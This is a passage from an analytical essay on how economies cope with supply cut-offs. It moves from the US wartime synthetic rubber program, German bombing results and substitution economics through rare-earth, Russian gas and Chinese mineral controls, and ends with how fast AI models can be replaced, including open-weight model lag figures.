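The government paid for the plants and owned them, while private companies built and ran them for a fee. The four largest rubber companies had each designed their own polymerization plant. In May 1942 the Rubber Reserve Company, the federal agency in charge, adopted a compromise design for all new plants, mainly to save scarce materials, though nobody had ever operated a plant of that design.

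### Rising targets and the fight over alcohol

At the time of Pearl Harbor, the government was planning for 40,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. On 12 January 1942 the War Production Board, the new agency directing American industry, announced a target of 400,000 tons. It raised the target to 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April. By summer the plan for GR-S alone was 705,000 tons, more than the 600,000 tons of all rubber the country had used in an average prewar year.

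These numbers were not based on a detailed study of military needs. In testimony reproduced by Solo, a Senate committee asked Jesse Jones who had set the target. He first replied that he did not know, then said that he had probably suggested each increase himself and the board had approved them.

Until May, the plan relied almost entirely on petroleum. Only 40,000 tons were to come from alcohol, and most of that alcohol would come from petroleum. Senators from farm states wanted to use grain instead. Guy Gillette of Iowa opened hearings in March, and his first witness was a Nebraska engineer who had been trying for months to interest the war agencies in turning surplus grain into alcohol.

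The farm senators had an economic interest in alcohol, but they also had good technical arguments. Soviet and Polish factories had made butadiene from alcohol for years, while Standard's butylene process had worked only in small tests. Alcohol plants were simpler to build and used less of the steel, valves and pumps that shipyards and refineries also needed. The government already owned huge grain stocks, so the war effort could easily spare some.

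Petroleum's advantage was that it promised cheaper butadiene over the long run. This mattered greatly to companies hoping to sell synthetic rubber after the war, but much less to a government that might run out of rubber in 1943.

Officials had objected that there wasn't enough alcohol. In early May, during the hearings, the War Production Board found that the country could make 540 million gallons a year, not 280 million. Jones later told the Baruch committee, "When the fire got hot, the boys found alcohol." On 24 May the board assigned enough alcohol for 220,000 short tons of butadiene a year, about a third of the GR-S program. The alcohol plants mostly replaced plants that would have used butane.

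The agencies had no independent technical staff to judge rival processes. The chemist Chaim Weizmann, later president of Israel, came from Britain that May with a method for making butadiene from grain by way of butyl alcohol. The government's technical advisers told him that purifying butadiene was no great problem, but Solo notes that it caused trouble throughout the war.

In July both houses of Congress passed a bill to create a separate agency, with first claim on materials, to make rubber from farm and forest products. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August. He argued that it would take steel and copper from ships and ammunition so that people could drive for pleasure, and that the grain might be needed for food if there were a drought. The existing program would already use almost 100 million bushels. In the same message he appointed the Baruch committee, whose report estimated the wheat surplus,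 after all foreseeable food needs, at more than 1,250 million bushels.

### What the committee changed

Conant and colleagues asked mainly for more capacity, raising the GR-S target to 845,000 tons a year and the total for all synthetic rubbers to about 1.1 million. They also wanted a single official to take over from the agencies that had been quarreling about the program. On 17 September Roosevelt created the post of Rubber Director, and William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, took the job.

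Jeffers had less power than his title suggested. The Rubber Reserve Company still financed and built the plants, and the committee had told him not to change the processes. Solo describes Jeffers's main task as getting equipment and materials for the plants ahead of competing war programs. Field thinks this probably made large quantities of GR-S available sooner, but worsened coordination with the suppliers of other tire ingredients.

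Several of the committee's additions achieved little. It had asked for 100,000 short tons a year of "quick butadiene" from idle refinery equipment, which it thought could be running within six months. Petroleum officials had proposed a similar scheme in February 1942, when many refineries had spare capacity, but construction did not start until nearly a year later, when the refineries were busy again. Secondhand equipment broke down and had to be replaced. This kind of cracking produced about 7,000 short tons of butadiene in 1943 and 48,000 in 1944.

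The committee also wanted more neoprene, an older synthetic rubber that it considered as good as natural rubber for heavy tires. But after further tests, the military had decided by February 1943 to use neoprene tires only as a last resort. In March 1943 officials suspended a program to make Thiokol, a synthetic for retreading car tires. They never asked for the extra plant the committee had suggested for making butadiene from grain.

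### Making the stock last

Until the plants were running, the country had to use less rubber. In a normal year, private cars alone used about 250,000 tons, and in 1942 their tires were wearing out eight times faster than owners could replace them. The committee feared that most of the 27 million cars would be off the road within a year or so, leaving many war workers with no way to get to their jobs.

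Jeffers imposed the 35-mile-an-hour limit on 26 September, and nationwide gasoline rationing took effect on 1 December. Rationing was meant to cut average driving to 5,000 miles a year, from about 9,000 before the war and 6,700 in mid-1942. At prewar rates of wear, 5,000 miles would use about 139,000 tons of rubber a year. If slower driving also made tires last 40 percent longer, as the committee expected, the figure would fall to about 99,000. Full compliance would have saved about 150,000 tons a year compared with prewar driving, not far short of the GR-S that the plants made in 1943. But most of the rubber saved was already on the road, and the savings did not add to the stock available for military tires.

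Only about 60 percent of worn tires were sound enough to retread, and the rest had to be replaced. For both retreads and replacements, the committee relied mainly on *reclaimed rubber*, which factories recover from scrap. Treads made from it lasted only 20 to 25 percent as long as natural rubber treads. The committee was even interested in asphalt-soaked carpet that drivers could fit over a worn-out tire to get another 1,000 to 2,000 miles in town.

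A national scrap drive in June 1942 brought in a reported 450,000 tons. Conant and colleagues suspected double counting and expected about 300,000 tons of reclaimed rubber from the drive. The reclaiming plants could make only 350,000 tons a year, and existing scrap and normal collections would keep them busy for about 18 months, so more scrap would not have helped in the meantime. The committee recommended a 20 percent increase in reclaiming capacity and suggested waiting about a year before another drive.

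By September the armed forces had also cut their demand for natural rubber, the Army by about 45 percent and the Navy by about 35 percent, partly by using reclaimed rubber and other materials.

Rubber imports from Latin America fell far short of forecasts. In the spring of 1942 the United States signed agreements to buy the region's spare rubber, most of it from wild trees in the Amazon. Brazil recruited about 50,000 people to tap the trees. Conditions were often terrible, and many died. Planners had predicted 60,000 tons in 1943 and 120,000 in 1944, but deliveries were 26,200 and 32,800 tons, or about 5 percent of American consumption in each year.

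The Rubber Reserve Company also bought the whole output of the tire maker Firestone's plantation in Liberia. The plantation supplied 23 percent of imports in 1943, but imports were so low that this covered only about 2 percent of consumption. Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), the one large Asian producer still in Allied hands, was a more important source. A joint British and American board redirected its rubber to the United States and the Soviet Union. By Field's account, American stocks of natural rubber would otherwise have run out in 1944.

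### Plants and output

The first large butadiene plant opened in February 1943, 10 months after the cut-off and 13 months after the government set its 400,000-ton target. Field lists eight plants, and the table compares them with their rated capacities. The last column is based on the assumption that each plant started on the first day of its opening month.

| Opened | Months from cut-off | Feedstock | Rated capacity (tons a year) | Output to June 1944 (tons) | Output as share of rating |
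|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1943 | 10 | Alcohol | 80,000 | 151,190 | 133% |
| April 1943 | 12 | Petroleum | 30,000 | 22,210 | 59% |
| May 1943 | 13 | Petroleum | 15,000 | 20,600 | 118% |
| July 1943 | 15 | Alcohol | 80,000 | 95,380 | 119% |
| August 1943 | 16 | Alcohol | 60,000 | 74,800 | 136% |
| February 1944 | 22 | Petroleum | 100,000 | 18,180 | 44% |
| April 1944 | 24 | Petroleum | 50,000 | 3,580 | 29% |
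| August 1944 | 28 | Petroleum | 55,000 | – | – |

Field gives these figures in long tons, but they are probably short tons, the government's usual unit for butadiene. They fit Solo's annual totals in short tons, and long tons would imply an unrealistically high rate for the alcohol plants in early 1944.

The three alcohol plants made 321,370 of the 425,360 tons of butadiene produced up to June 1944, or 76 percent. By the committee's estimates, the stock of natural rubber would have run out in the month the third plant opened.

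The farm senators were right that alcohol plants were easier to build. The petroleum plants competed with the high-octane aviation gasoline program for equipment, workers and butylene. The committee had thought that good administration could control this conflict, but the Rubber Director's office repeatedly blamed the aviation program for delays in 1943 and 1944. Technical problems also kept a plant that made butadiene from butane at no more than 60 percent of its rated capacity in 1944.

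Solo gives annual butadiene output and, for 1943, the output of GR-S:

| Year | Butadiene (short tons) | Share from alcohol | GR-S (long tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 157,435 | 82% | 181,470 |
| 1944 | 557,605 | 65% | 610,000–700,000 (estimate) |
| 1945 | 575,482 | – | 725,000 (estimate) |

The 1945 estimate is Solo's, converted from butadiene at about 1.26 long tons of rubber per short ton of butadiene. The 1944 range comes from applying that ratio and the government's more cautious ratio of 1.1. Output in 1942 was negligible, and the committee had expected none from the government's GR-S plants before 1943.

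In August 1944 the alcohol plants were making butadiene at a rate of 412,544 short tons a year, almost twice their rated capacity. Solo calculates that with alcohol output at that level, the country needed only 163,000 tons of other capacity to match its best year, but it built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. He concludes that nearly all the resources spent on the petroleum plants were wasted. Field also doubts that the United States needed petroleum-based butadiene to win the war.

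That judgment depends on hindsight. In 1942 the committee's experts thought butadiene plants might exceed their ratings by 15 to 20 percent. At 20 percent above rating, the alcohol plants would have made 264,000 tons, less than half of the 1945 total. Even their actual output left 163,000 tons to be made from other sources, so "nearly all" is too strong unless the government had built more alcohol plants instead. The evidence does support a smaller petroleum program and an earlier start on alcohol.

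### How successful was it?

The program looks most impressive in 1944, the second full year after the committee's report. By then the plants were making at least as much rubber a year as the whole country had used in an average year before the war. The committee had written that creating such a large industry would normally take a dozen years.

The record for 1943, which the committee had called the critical year, is much weaker:

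| 1943 output (long tons) | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GR-S | 400,000 | 181,470 |
| Butyl | 62,000 | 1,373 |
| All synthetic rubber, with the committee's additions | 596,000 | 217,235 |

The forecast for GR-S assumed that every plant would open on time, and the committee hoped its additions would raise output to 450,000 tons. It had expected the country's rubber supplies to run out if production reached only 200,000 tons. Actual production was below that, but the supplies lasted. Total synthetic output was just above the original deficit of 211,000 tons and well short of the 331,000 tons needed to cover the deficit and protect the working inventory.

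The United States avoided running out of rubber by using less than planned and letting its reserve shrink. Solo reports that officials sharply cut military allocations and exports. At the end of 1943, the natural rubber stock was 139,594 tons, about 84,000 below the committee's forecast. Solo considers the program a failure by its own objectives and says it had no serious consequences because of the "fortunate turn of world events". The Soviet Union had held Stalingrad, and the Allies had put off their invasion of France until 1944.

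In early 1944, plants began making synthetic rubber faster than factories could use it, and stocks rose from 43,806 tons to 104,495 in the first half of the year. A shortage of milling capacity, which the committee had foreseen, held back the factories from January to August. A shortage of workers followed, and then one of carbon black in early 1945. By tonnage alone, replacing the lost rubber took about two years from the cut-off, since supply in 1944 roughly matched the committee's estimate of 672,000 tons for essential needs.

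Stocks of natural rubber were still shrinking. Technical advisers had told the committee that manufacturers would need to blend in no more than 10 percent natural rubber, and that the country could manage without any after 1944. By the end of the war, manufacturers actually needed about 30 percent overall. Aircraft and large truck tires still had to be made entirely of natural rubber, so a surplus of GR-S could not relieve a shortage of those tires.

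The stock of natural rubber fell by about 46,000 tons during 1944, to 93,650 tons. At that rate it would have lasted another two years, or less if factories kept some as working inventory. The War Production Board, which assumed an invasion of Japan, predicted that it would run out in 1946. So the country had found no full substitute for natural rubber in the heaviest tires when Japan surrendered, 40 months after the cut-off.

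Solo also argues that the target was too high. The first 200,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year might have been invaluable to the war effort, but the 800,000th ton might have had no military value at all, and the plants to make it used materials that other programs needed. The committee never compared the benefits of different levels of output. Solo points out that Germany fought a mechanized war on far less. In 1943 it used about 119,000 metric tons of new rubber, roughly a quarter of American consumption. That figure includes synthetic rubber used in occupied Europe. He concedes that the American economy depended much more on cars and trucks, and that American armies fought much farther from home.

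The rubber cost about 72 cents a pound, more than three times the prewar price of natural rubber, based on Field's totals for construction and two years' operation and wartime output of about three billion pounds. That somewhat overstates the cost because it counts the full cost of building the plants against wartime output, and many of them went on to supply a profitable peacetime industry.

### Did rubber delay the invasion of France?

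American planners originally hoped to invade France in 1943. Field argues that the rubber shortage, along with other problems such as a lack of landing craft, made that nearly impossible. American rubber consumption rose by about 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, and he treats the increase as a rough measure of what the invasion required. Invading a year earlier would have required that much extra rubber in 1943. Using the entire year-end stock of natural rubber would have supplied about 140,000 tons, leaving a gap of about 83,000.

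The War Production Board's director of rubber programs took a very different view, stating in November 1945 that "no military operation was delayed because rubber equipment was lacking." Field doubts this, noting that in 1944 the Army stripped tires from vehicles at home to send to Europe, and accepted new vehicles without spare tires and sometimes without any tires.

Those measures show that the shortage affected the Army, but Field's estimate of the invasion's needs is probably too high. The committee's 1942 forecast put military demand at 325,000 tons in both 1943 and 1944. The big planned increase was for private cars, from no GR-S in 1943 to 185,000 tons in 1944. If they received anything close to that amount, civilian driving explains most of the increase Field assigns to the invasion. Subtracting the full 185,000 tons from that increase leaves only about 37,000, which the stock at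 the end of 1943 could have supplied even with 50,000 tons set aside for American factories.

Field's calculation is also too generous because it assumes the country could use its last ton of natural rubber. An army preparing for a long campaign in France could not have planned on that, especially since its trucks and aircraft needed tires that could not be made from GR-S. Officials were already cutting military rubber allocations in 1943, without an invasion to support. The rubber shortage would have made an invasion that year riskier and harder to sustain, but the consumption figures do not show that it ruled one out.

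## Why cut-offs hurt less than expected: bombing surveys, economists and later embargoes

American rubber supplies lasted through 1943 even though the new plants made less than the Baruch committee had thought necessary. Experts have often overestimated the effect of a cut-off because they assume that a country needs all of the material it uses. Allied planners made a similar assumption when they chose which German industries to bomb, and the results of the bombing became some of the best evidence on how a modern economy copes with a sudden shortage.

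### Ball bearings and synthetic oil

Tanks, aircraft and heavy guns contained ball bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction. In 1943, plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. On 17 August, 200 American bombers attacked them. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff examined German industrial records and questioned officials, found that Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level. If other plants kept up their production, Germany's total output of bearings fell by about a third.

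The bombers returned on 14 October and again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 aircraft. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. By the autumn of 1944, despite further raids, bearing production was back at its earlier level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

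German companies had substantial stocks, and Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) add in their *Supplement to "What If?"* that Germany also imported bearings from Sweden. The bombs damaged machine tools much less than they damaged buildings, so companies could move production to scattered sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. In a 1962 article, the American economist Mancur Olson pointed out that manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain ones would do, as Harrison recounts in a VoxEU column. In the reserve-time formula, essential use was well below actual use, so losing a third of the supply left little or no monthly shortfall.

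The attack on oil went very differently. In early 1944 Germany got nearly all its aviation gasoline from 13 plants that made fuel from coal, and the rest from three new ones. American bombers made preliminary attacks on 12 and 28 May, and the main campaign began after the Allied landings in France in June.

| Monthly output (tons) | Before the attacks | Early summer 1944 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
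| All fuel from the synthetic plants | 316,000 | 107,000 (June) | 17,000 |
| Aviation gasoline | 175,000 | 30,000 (July) | 5,000 |

The government put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the plants. Leuna, where BASF had built its second ammonia plant in 1916–17, was now the largest of the synthetic oil plants. After the first attack stopped production, several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. After the second, it took six days to restart and reached 75 percent of capacity in early July. But bombers attacked Leuna 22 times, and from the first attack to the end of the war its output averaged 9 percent of capacity.

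From May onward, Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. Its army was counting on capturing Allied fuel when it attacked in the Ardennes in December. Early in 1945, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline.

The raids also cut the supply of synthetic nitrogen, because the largest producers were at the same sites. Monthly output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. As in the First World War, the government took nitrogen from farms to keep explosives makers supplied. Farms had received 54 percent of the nitrogen in the 1943–44 crop year. Officials planned to give them 25 percent the next year, then decided to give them none. Once farms had no more nitrogen to give up, explosives production fell too, and factories mixed rock salt into the filling of shells to stretch it.

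Bearing and synthetic oil production were both concentrated in a few places, so concentration alone does not explain why only bearings recovered. Companies could spread bearing production among small workshops, but a synthetic oil plant was a huge, connected system that was hard to break up. Oil had been scarce throughout the war, so there were fewer inessential uses left to cut. Synthetic oil was also itself a substitute, and Germany lost the main alternative when Soviet troops occupied Romania's oilfields in August 1944. By then, long-range escort fighters had weakened the German air force, so the Allies could attack the plants faster than the Germans could repair them.

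The American and British survey teams disagreed about how much the oil raids mattered. Harrison reports that the Americans thought the Allies should have bombed the plants sooner and more often, whereas the British thought attacks on railways contributed more to the final collapse of fuel supplies. The British compared 31 railway districts and found that shipments fell only in the 23 that bombers had attacked. Weapons production fell a month or two later. Harrison notes that the evidence linking shipments to weapons production covers only ten months, in a country where everything was collapsing at once. He also writes that the Allies did not bomb the oil plants repeatedly, which seems inconsistent with the record at Leuna.

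### No good is essential at the margin

Olson generalized from the ball-bearing case in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), where he asked how Britain had avoided famine in three major wars. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942, food imports were arriving at half the rate of the war's first nine months. Yet throughout the war, calories per person stayed about the same and the government never rationed bread or potatoes.

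Olson argued that no good is essential *at the margin*, because the last ton a country uses isn't vital just because the first ton is. If a country that uses grain for bread, animal feed and beer loses a tenth of its grain, it can brew less beer, and nobody goes without bread. In Olson's words, it is the "type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury." He criticized planners who relied on models with fixed recipes, in which a shortage of any input stops production of everything made with it.

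Olson himself stated two conditions for the argument. The country has to be rich enough to have many inessential uses for the material, and the cut-off has to be partial, so that enough remains for the essential ones. According to VoxEU, some poorer countries struggled to feed their people even though they were nearly self-sufficient in food when they entered the war. Olson cited German oil in 1944 as a case where substitutes ran out.

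American rubber met the first condition very well, since the country could save a great deal of rubber by driving less. It met the second badly, because almost all of the natural rubber supply had been lost and the heaviest tires still needed it. Olson's reasoning explains why the country got through 1943, but it does not show that the stock would have lasted through 1946.

### Slow but eventually powerful

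Harrison concludes from the world wars that economic warfare works slowly because economies adapt, but is powerful in the end because adapting uses up resources. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) describes how this happens. At first a country draws down its stocks and gives up the least valuable uses of scarce goods. If the attack continues, the country has smaller stocks and fewer easy savings left, so each further loss does more harm. Civilians bear most of the losses, which lets arms factories keep going until civilians can give up nothing more.

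The British survey measured part of this effect. It compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped, between April 1943 and June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the others. War production fell only 6 percent short, and that gap shrank over time, so an attacker who looked only at weapons would have seen less than half of the damage.

Preparing for a blockade can also make a country more vulnerable. In the 1930s Germany, Italy and Japan replaced many of the imports that were easiest to do without or to make at home. Their remaining imports were increasingly materials like oil and high-grade iron ore, which they could not produce at any price. As a result, losing one more shipload would hurt them more than before, even though they traded less.

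All these lessons rest on narrow evidence. Harrison warns that at least 80 percent of what people think they know about economic warfare comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945. Germany had a large chemical industry and many skilled engineers, so other countries may adapt less well. Broadberry and Harrison try to correct this bias with eight case studies going back to 1688. The American Confederacy tried to force Britain to help it by withholding cotton, and failed. South Africa built a synthetic oil industry under sanctions. Japan delayed but could not prevent economic collapse under an American submarine blockade. These cases also show countries adapting at a rising cost. But the editors chose them for variety, so they are not a representative sample, and in most of them nobody can separate the effect of economic pressure from that of other events, such as defeats in battle.

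### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily users replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. At an elasticity of 0, users keep the same proportions whatever the price. If one input's relative price doubles, users reduce its use relative to the other by about 7 percent at an elasticity of 0.1, and by half at an elasticity of 1.

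Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula to show what the number implies for a whole economy. Suppose an input is worth a share *s* of output, and its supply falls to a fraction *g* of what it was while all other inputs stay the same. If output was 1 before the cut and the elasticity is *σ*, output afterward is:

**[s × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ − 1))**

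At an elasticity of 0 this becomes simply *g*, and at 1 it becomes *g* to the power *s*.

If an input worth 4 percent of output is cut by 10 percent, *s* is 0.04 and *g* is 0.9. At an elasticity of 0.1, the first exponent is −9, and 0.9 to the power −9 is about 2.58. Multiplying by 0.04 and adding 0.96 gives 1.063. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.993, a loss of about 0.7 percent. The table also shows deeper cuts in the same input.

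| Cut in the input | Output loss at elasticity 0 | At 0.1 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 8.8% |

In the top row, a little flexibility removes most of the loss. With none, a tenth of the country's workers and machines would stand idle for lack of the input. With a little, most of them could keep producing, because the input is a small part of the total and other inputs can make up for it. Moll and colleagues make the same point with an example closer to natural gas, in which an input worth 1 percent of output falls by 20 percent. Output then falls by 20 percent if the elasticity is 0, but by only 2.7 percent if it is 0.05.

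The lower rows are much less reassuring, because an elasticity of 0.1 hardly helps when 90 percent of the input disappears. At any elasticity below 1, output falls toward zero as the input runs out. The formula is therefore consistent with Olson's view that the size of the cut matters as much as the kind of good. It simplifies by using a single elasticity for every size of cut, although in practice people make the easiest substitutions first.

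### Why an economy is more flexible than a factory

Managers who say they cannot replace an input are often right about their own plants. Bachmann and colleagues call this the "engineering view" and argue that it misleads when applied to a whole country.

Suppose two factories each make 100 units of the same product. The first needs three tons of gas per unit and the second needs one, and neither can change its recipe. Together they use 400 tons. If the supply falls by 20 percent, to 320 tons, the first factory can absorb the whole cut by making about 27 fewer units, and the second can carry on as before. Total output then falls by only 13 percent, or less if the second factory has spare capacity. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms with rigid recipes can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1, given the right mix of recipes.

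A country can also import products that take a lot of the scarce input to make. A chemical company that cannot afford gas to make ammonia can buy ammonia from abroad, and its customers hardly notice. A wartime blockade stops much of this trade, which is one reason to expect peacetime embargoes to do less damage than the cut-offs of 1914 and 1942. Companies can also adapt more when they have more time. They cannot convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but they may manage it in a few months.

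### Rare earths, 2010

The rare earths are metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, glass polish and electronics. In 2010 China was almost the only supplier of most of them. After a territorial dispute with Japan that year, it tightened its limits on exports. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, treat the episode as a best-case test for sanctions, because China had a near-monopoly and important Japanese industries relied on its exports.

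They found that market adjustments kept down the cost to Japan. Bachmann and colleagues, summarizing their work, report that Japanese glass companies began recycling their cerium polish. Some headphone makers had used rare earths only because they were cheap, and stopped using them altogether. New suppliers took longer, entering the market after two years even though they had started investing long before the embargo. One of them survived later price fluctuations thanks to a long-term contract that the Japanese government supported.

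Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied the longer-term effects on industries around the world. They measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much of each rare earth it used, directly and through its suppliers, and how hard that element was to replace. After 2010, the more exposed industries outside China filed more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them, and their productivity rose relative to other industries. For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, annual export growth rose by an extra 0.35 percentage points between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018.

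This happened even though rare earths were hard to replace. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labor was well below 1 in most industries. They argue that this difficulty drove the research, because companies that cannot easily switch away from an expensive input gain a lot by learning to use less of it. In their model of the world economy, new technology cancels out almost all the harm to countries outside China.

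That last result depends on the model's assumptions about how much one company's innovations help others. The export figures are more reliable, but they compare industries with each other, so they cannot show how much the restrictions cost the world as a whole.

The embargo was also leaky. Bachmann and colleagues note that some authors doubt it was fully effective, and Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* attributes the leaks to Beijing's inability to police thousands of small miners. Human Progress reports that prices spiked in 2011 and soon fell back to their earlier level. Alfaro and colleagues, however, find that prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their old level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Japan never lost its supply of Chinese rare earths entirely, so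 the episode is weak evidence about the effects of a complete cut-off.

### Russian gas, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about half of its natural gas from Russia. In March, a group of economists that included Moll and Schularick forecast that if the supply stopped, Germany would lose 1 to 3 percent of its output in the first year. Many industry leaders expected far worse, and the chief executive of BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy.

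Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, made the most detailed case for a large loss. He assumed that the supply would stop in May and that Germany could replace only a third of the missing gas in the first year, leaving it 32 percent short. Households and power stations could save some gas, but industry would lose 53 percent of its supply. Krebs assumed that most gas-intensive factories could not switch fuels quickly, and calculated that their lost production would directly cost 1.6 percent of GDP. He multiplied this by two to five to allow for shortages spreading between industries, which gave a loss of 3.2 to 8 percent. Adding the effects of high prices and uncertainty on spending raised the estimate to between 5.2 and 12 percent.

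Russia cut its deliveries through the main pipeline in June and stopped them on 31 August. Moll and colleagues later found that Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Output in some energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 percent. But industrial production as a whole declined only slightly, and GDP fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

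This is good evidence against the large multipliers, since a steep fall in chemicals and glass did not bring down the industries that buy from them. It is weaker evidence against Krebs's other assumptions, because the shortage he modeled was much deeper than the real one. He also modeled a milder case, in which industry lost 33 percent of its gas, and estimated a supply-side loss of 1.2 to 3 percent of GDP, almost the same as the optimists' forecast. Much of the dispute was therefore about how much gas would be missing, and only partly about how well factories could cope without it.

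The delay until late August also gave Germany time to fill its gas storage. Moll and colleagues argue that Germany could have managed without the delay. Storage was about 65 percent full at the end of the following winter, and they calculate that it would still have been about 25 percent full if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March 2022. They assume that Germans would have used the same amount of gas either way.

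In *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, Krebs (2023) objects that flat GDP can hide a large loss, because economists had expected strong growth as the pandemic ended. He compares actual output with the forecast that five German research institutes published in spring 2022 and finds a loss of 4.3 percent. By the same method, the loss was 2.5 percent in the pandemic and 5.8 percent in the financial crisis of 2008–09.

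A comparison with a forecast is the right kind of test, but the 4.3 percent is not directly comparable with the 1 to 3 percent the optimists predicted. It covers every effect of the war, including higher prices for other fuels and the uncertainty that followed the invasion. Krebs also describes it both as the gap one year after the crisis began and as the sum of four quarterly gaps. If the gap widened over the year, the average loss was smaller than 4.3 percent on either definition.

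His evidence on wages is harder to answer. After inflation, German wages fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. The cost of the country's net energy imports rose from 70 billion euros to 137 billion, an increase equal to about 2 percent of national income. GDP measures what a country produces, so it does not show the higher prices people paid foreign suppliers for energy. German factories kept running, as arms factories had in both wars, but households paid much of the cost.

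### Chinese mineral controls since late 2024

In December 2024 China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors, fiber-optic cables and solar cells. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced new tariffs, China restricted exports of six rare earths and of the permanent magnets that contain them. Alfaro and colleagues describe these restrictions as an escalation of the earlier ban.

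The substitute supply was small when these controls began. Alfaro and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that China did about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of its processing. Other countries mined about 40 percent but processed only about 10 percent. If the two shares are measured the same way, as much as three-quarters of the ore mined outside China went to China for processing, so opening more mines would not have helped much without new refineries. Any refineries that have opened since then add to that 10 percent.

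In the 2010 episode, companies outside China needed two years to enter the market, even though they had already begun investing. At the same pace, new supply in response to the April 2025 controls would arrive around April 2027. Companies may do better this time, because they had warning from 2010 and some have since learned to use less. But those that made the easiest savings after 2010 cannot make them again.

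### The rubber program as a model

*The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, an essay in American Affairs, presents the wartime program as a "playbook" for replacing Chinese minerals. It describes how the government leased its plants to private operators for a dollar a year and agreed to buy their output, which removed most of the risk that had kept companies from building. The essay openly discusses the program's failures and recommends close cooperation with industry and a stockpile in case of delays.

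Some of its claims for the program are too strong. It puts American rubber production in 1945 at over a million tons, but Solo estimated 725,000 tons of GR-S, which was most of the synthetic total. It also says the Allied war effort would have stalled by 1944 without the program. That is possible, but the country had other ways to save rubber.

The financing would be the easiest part to copy, but the chemistry is a bigger obstacle. Ammonia and rubber are compounds of common elements, so chemists could make them from air, coal, oil or grain. Gallium and the rare earths are elements, so chemists can't make them from other elements. A country that loses its supply has to find ore, recycle scrap or redesign products to do without them. Alfaro and colleagues add that many rare earths are by-products of other mining, that processing them is toxic, and that mines and refineries take a long time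 to build.

The other difficulty is that prices may fall once the new plants are built. During the war, the American government needed rubber at almost any price, and no cheap imports could undercut the new plants until Japan surrendered. A government that builds refineries in peacetime has to expect China to lift its restrictions at some point, as it did in 2015. Prices would then fall, and the new producers might go out of business unless someone had promised to keep buying from them, as Japan did after 2010. Guayule growers had the same problem when rubber became cheap in the early 1930s.

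Stockpiling looks even better for minerals than it did for rubber. The main practical objection to a bigger rubber stockpile was its tonnage. Many products need only tiny amounts of rare earths, so a government could store several years' supply for its most important uses in far less space, provided it bought the stock while China was still selling.

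## How quickly AI systems can be replaced today

When Germany lost its nitrate and the United States lost its rubber, each had to build factories to make enough of a substitute. A company or government that loses access to an AI model can usually turn to a rival model that already exists. Switching may still take months, because its staff have built their tools around the old model. An AI-held bottleneck, meaning a function that only certain AI systems perform, would last longer if no rival could do the work and people had forgotten how to do it. It could last for years if the replacement needed new chip factories.

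### How far behind open-weight models are

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer can stop improving it but cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. A closed model is available only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it. The best models are usually closed, and several groups measure how far open-weight models trail them.

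Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looks up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score:

**lag = date of measurement − first date a closed model reached that score**

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
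|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was two months behind in early November and three months behind in early December. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open-weight models were also two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

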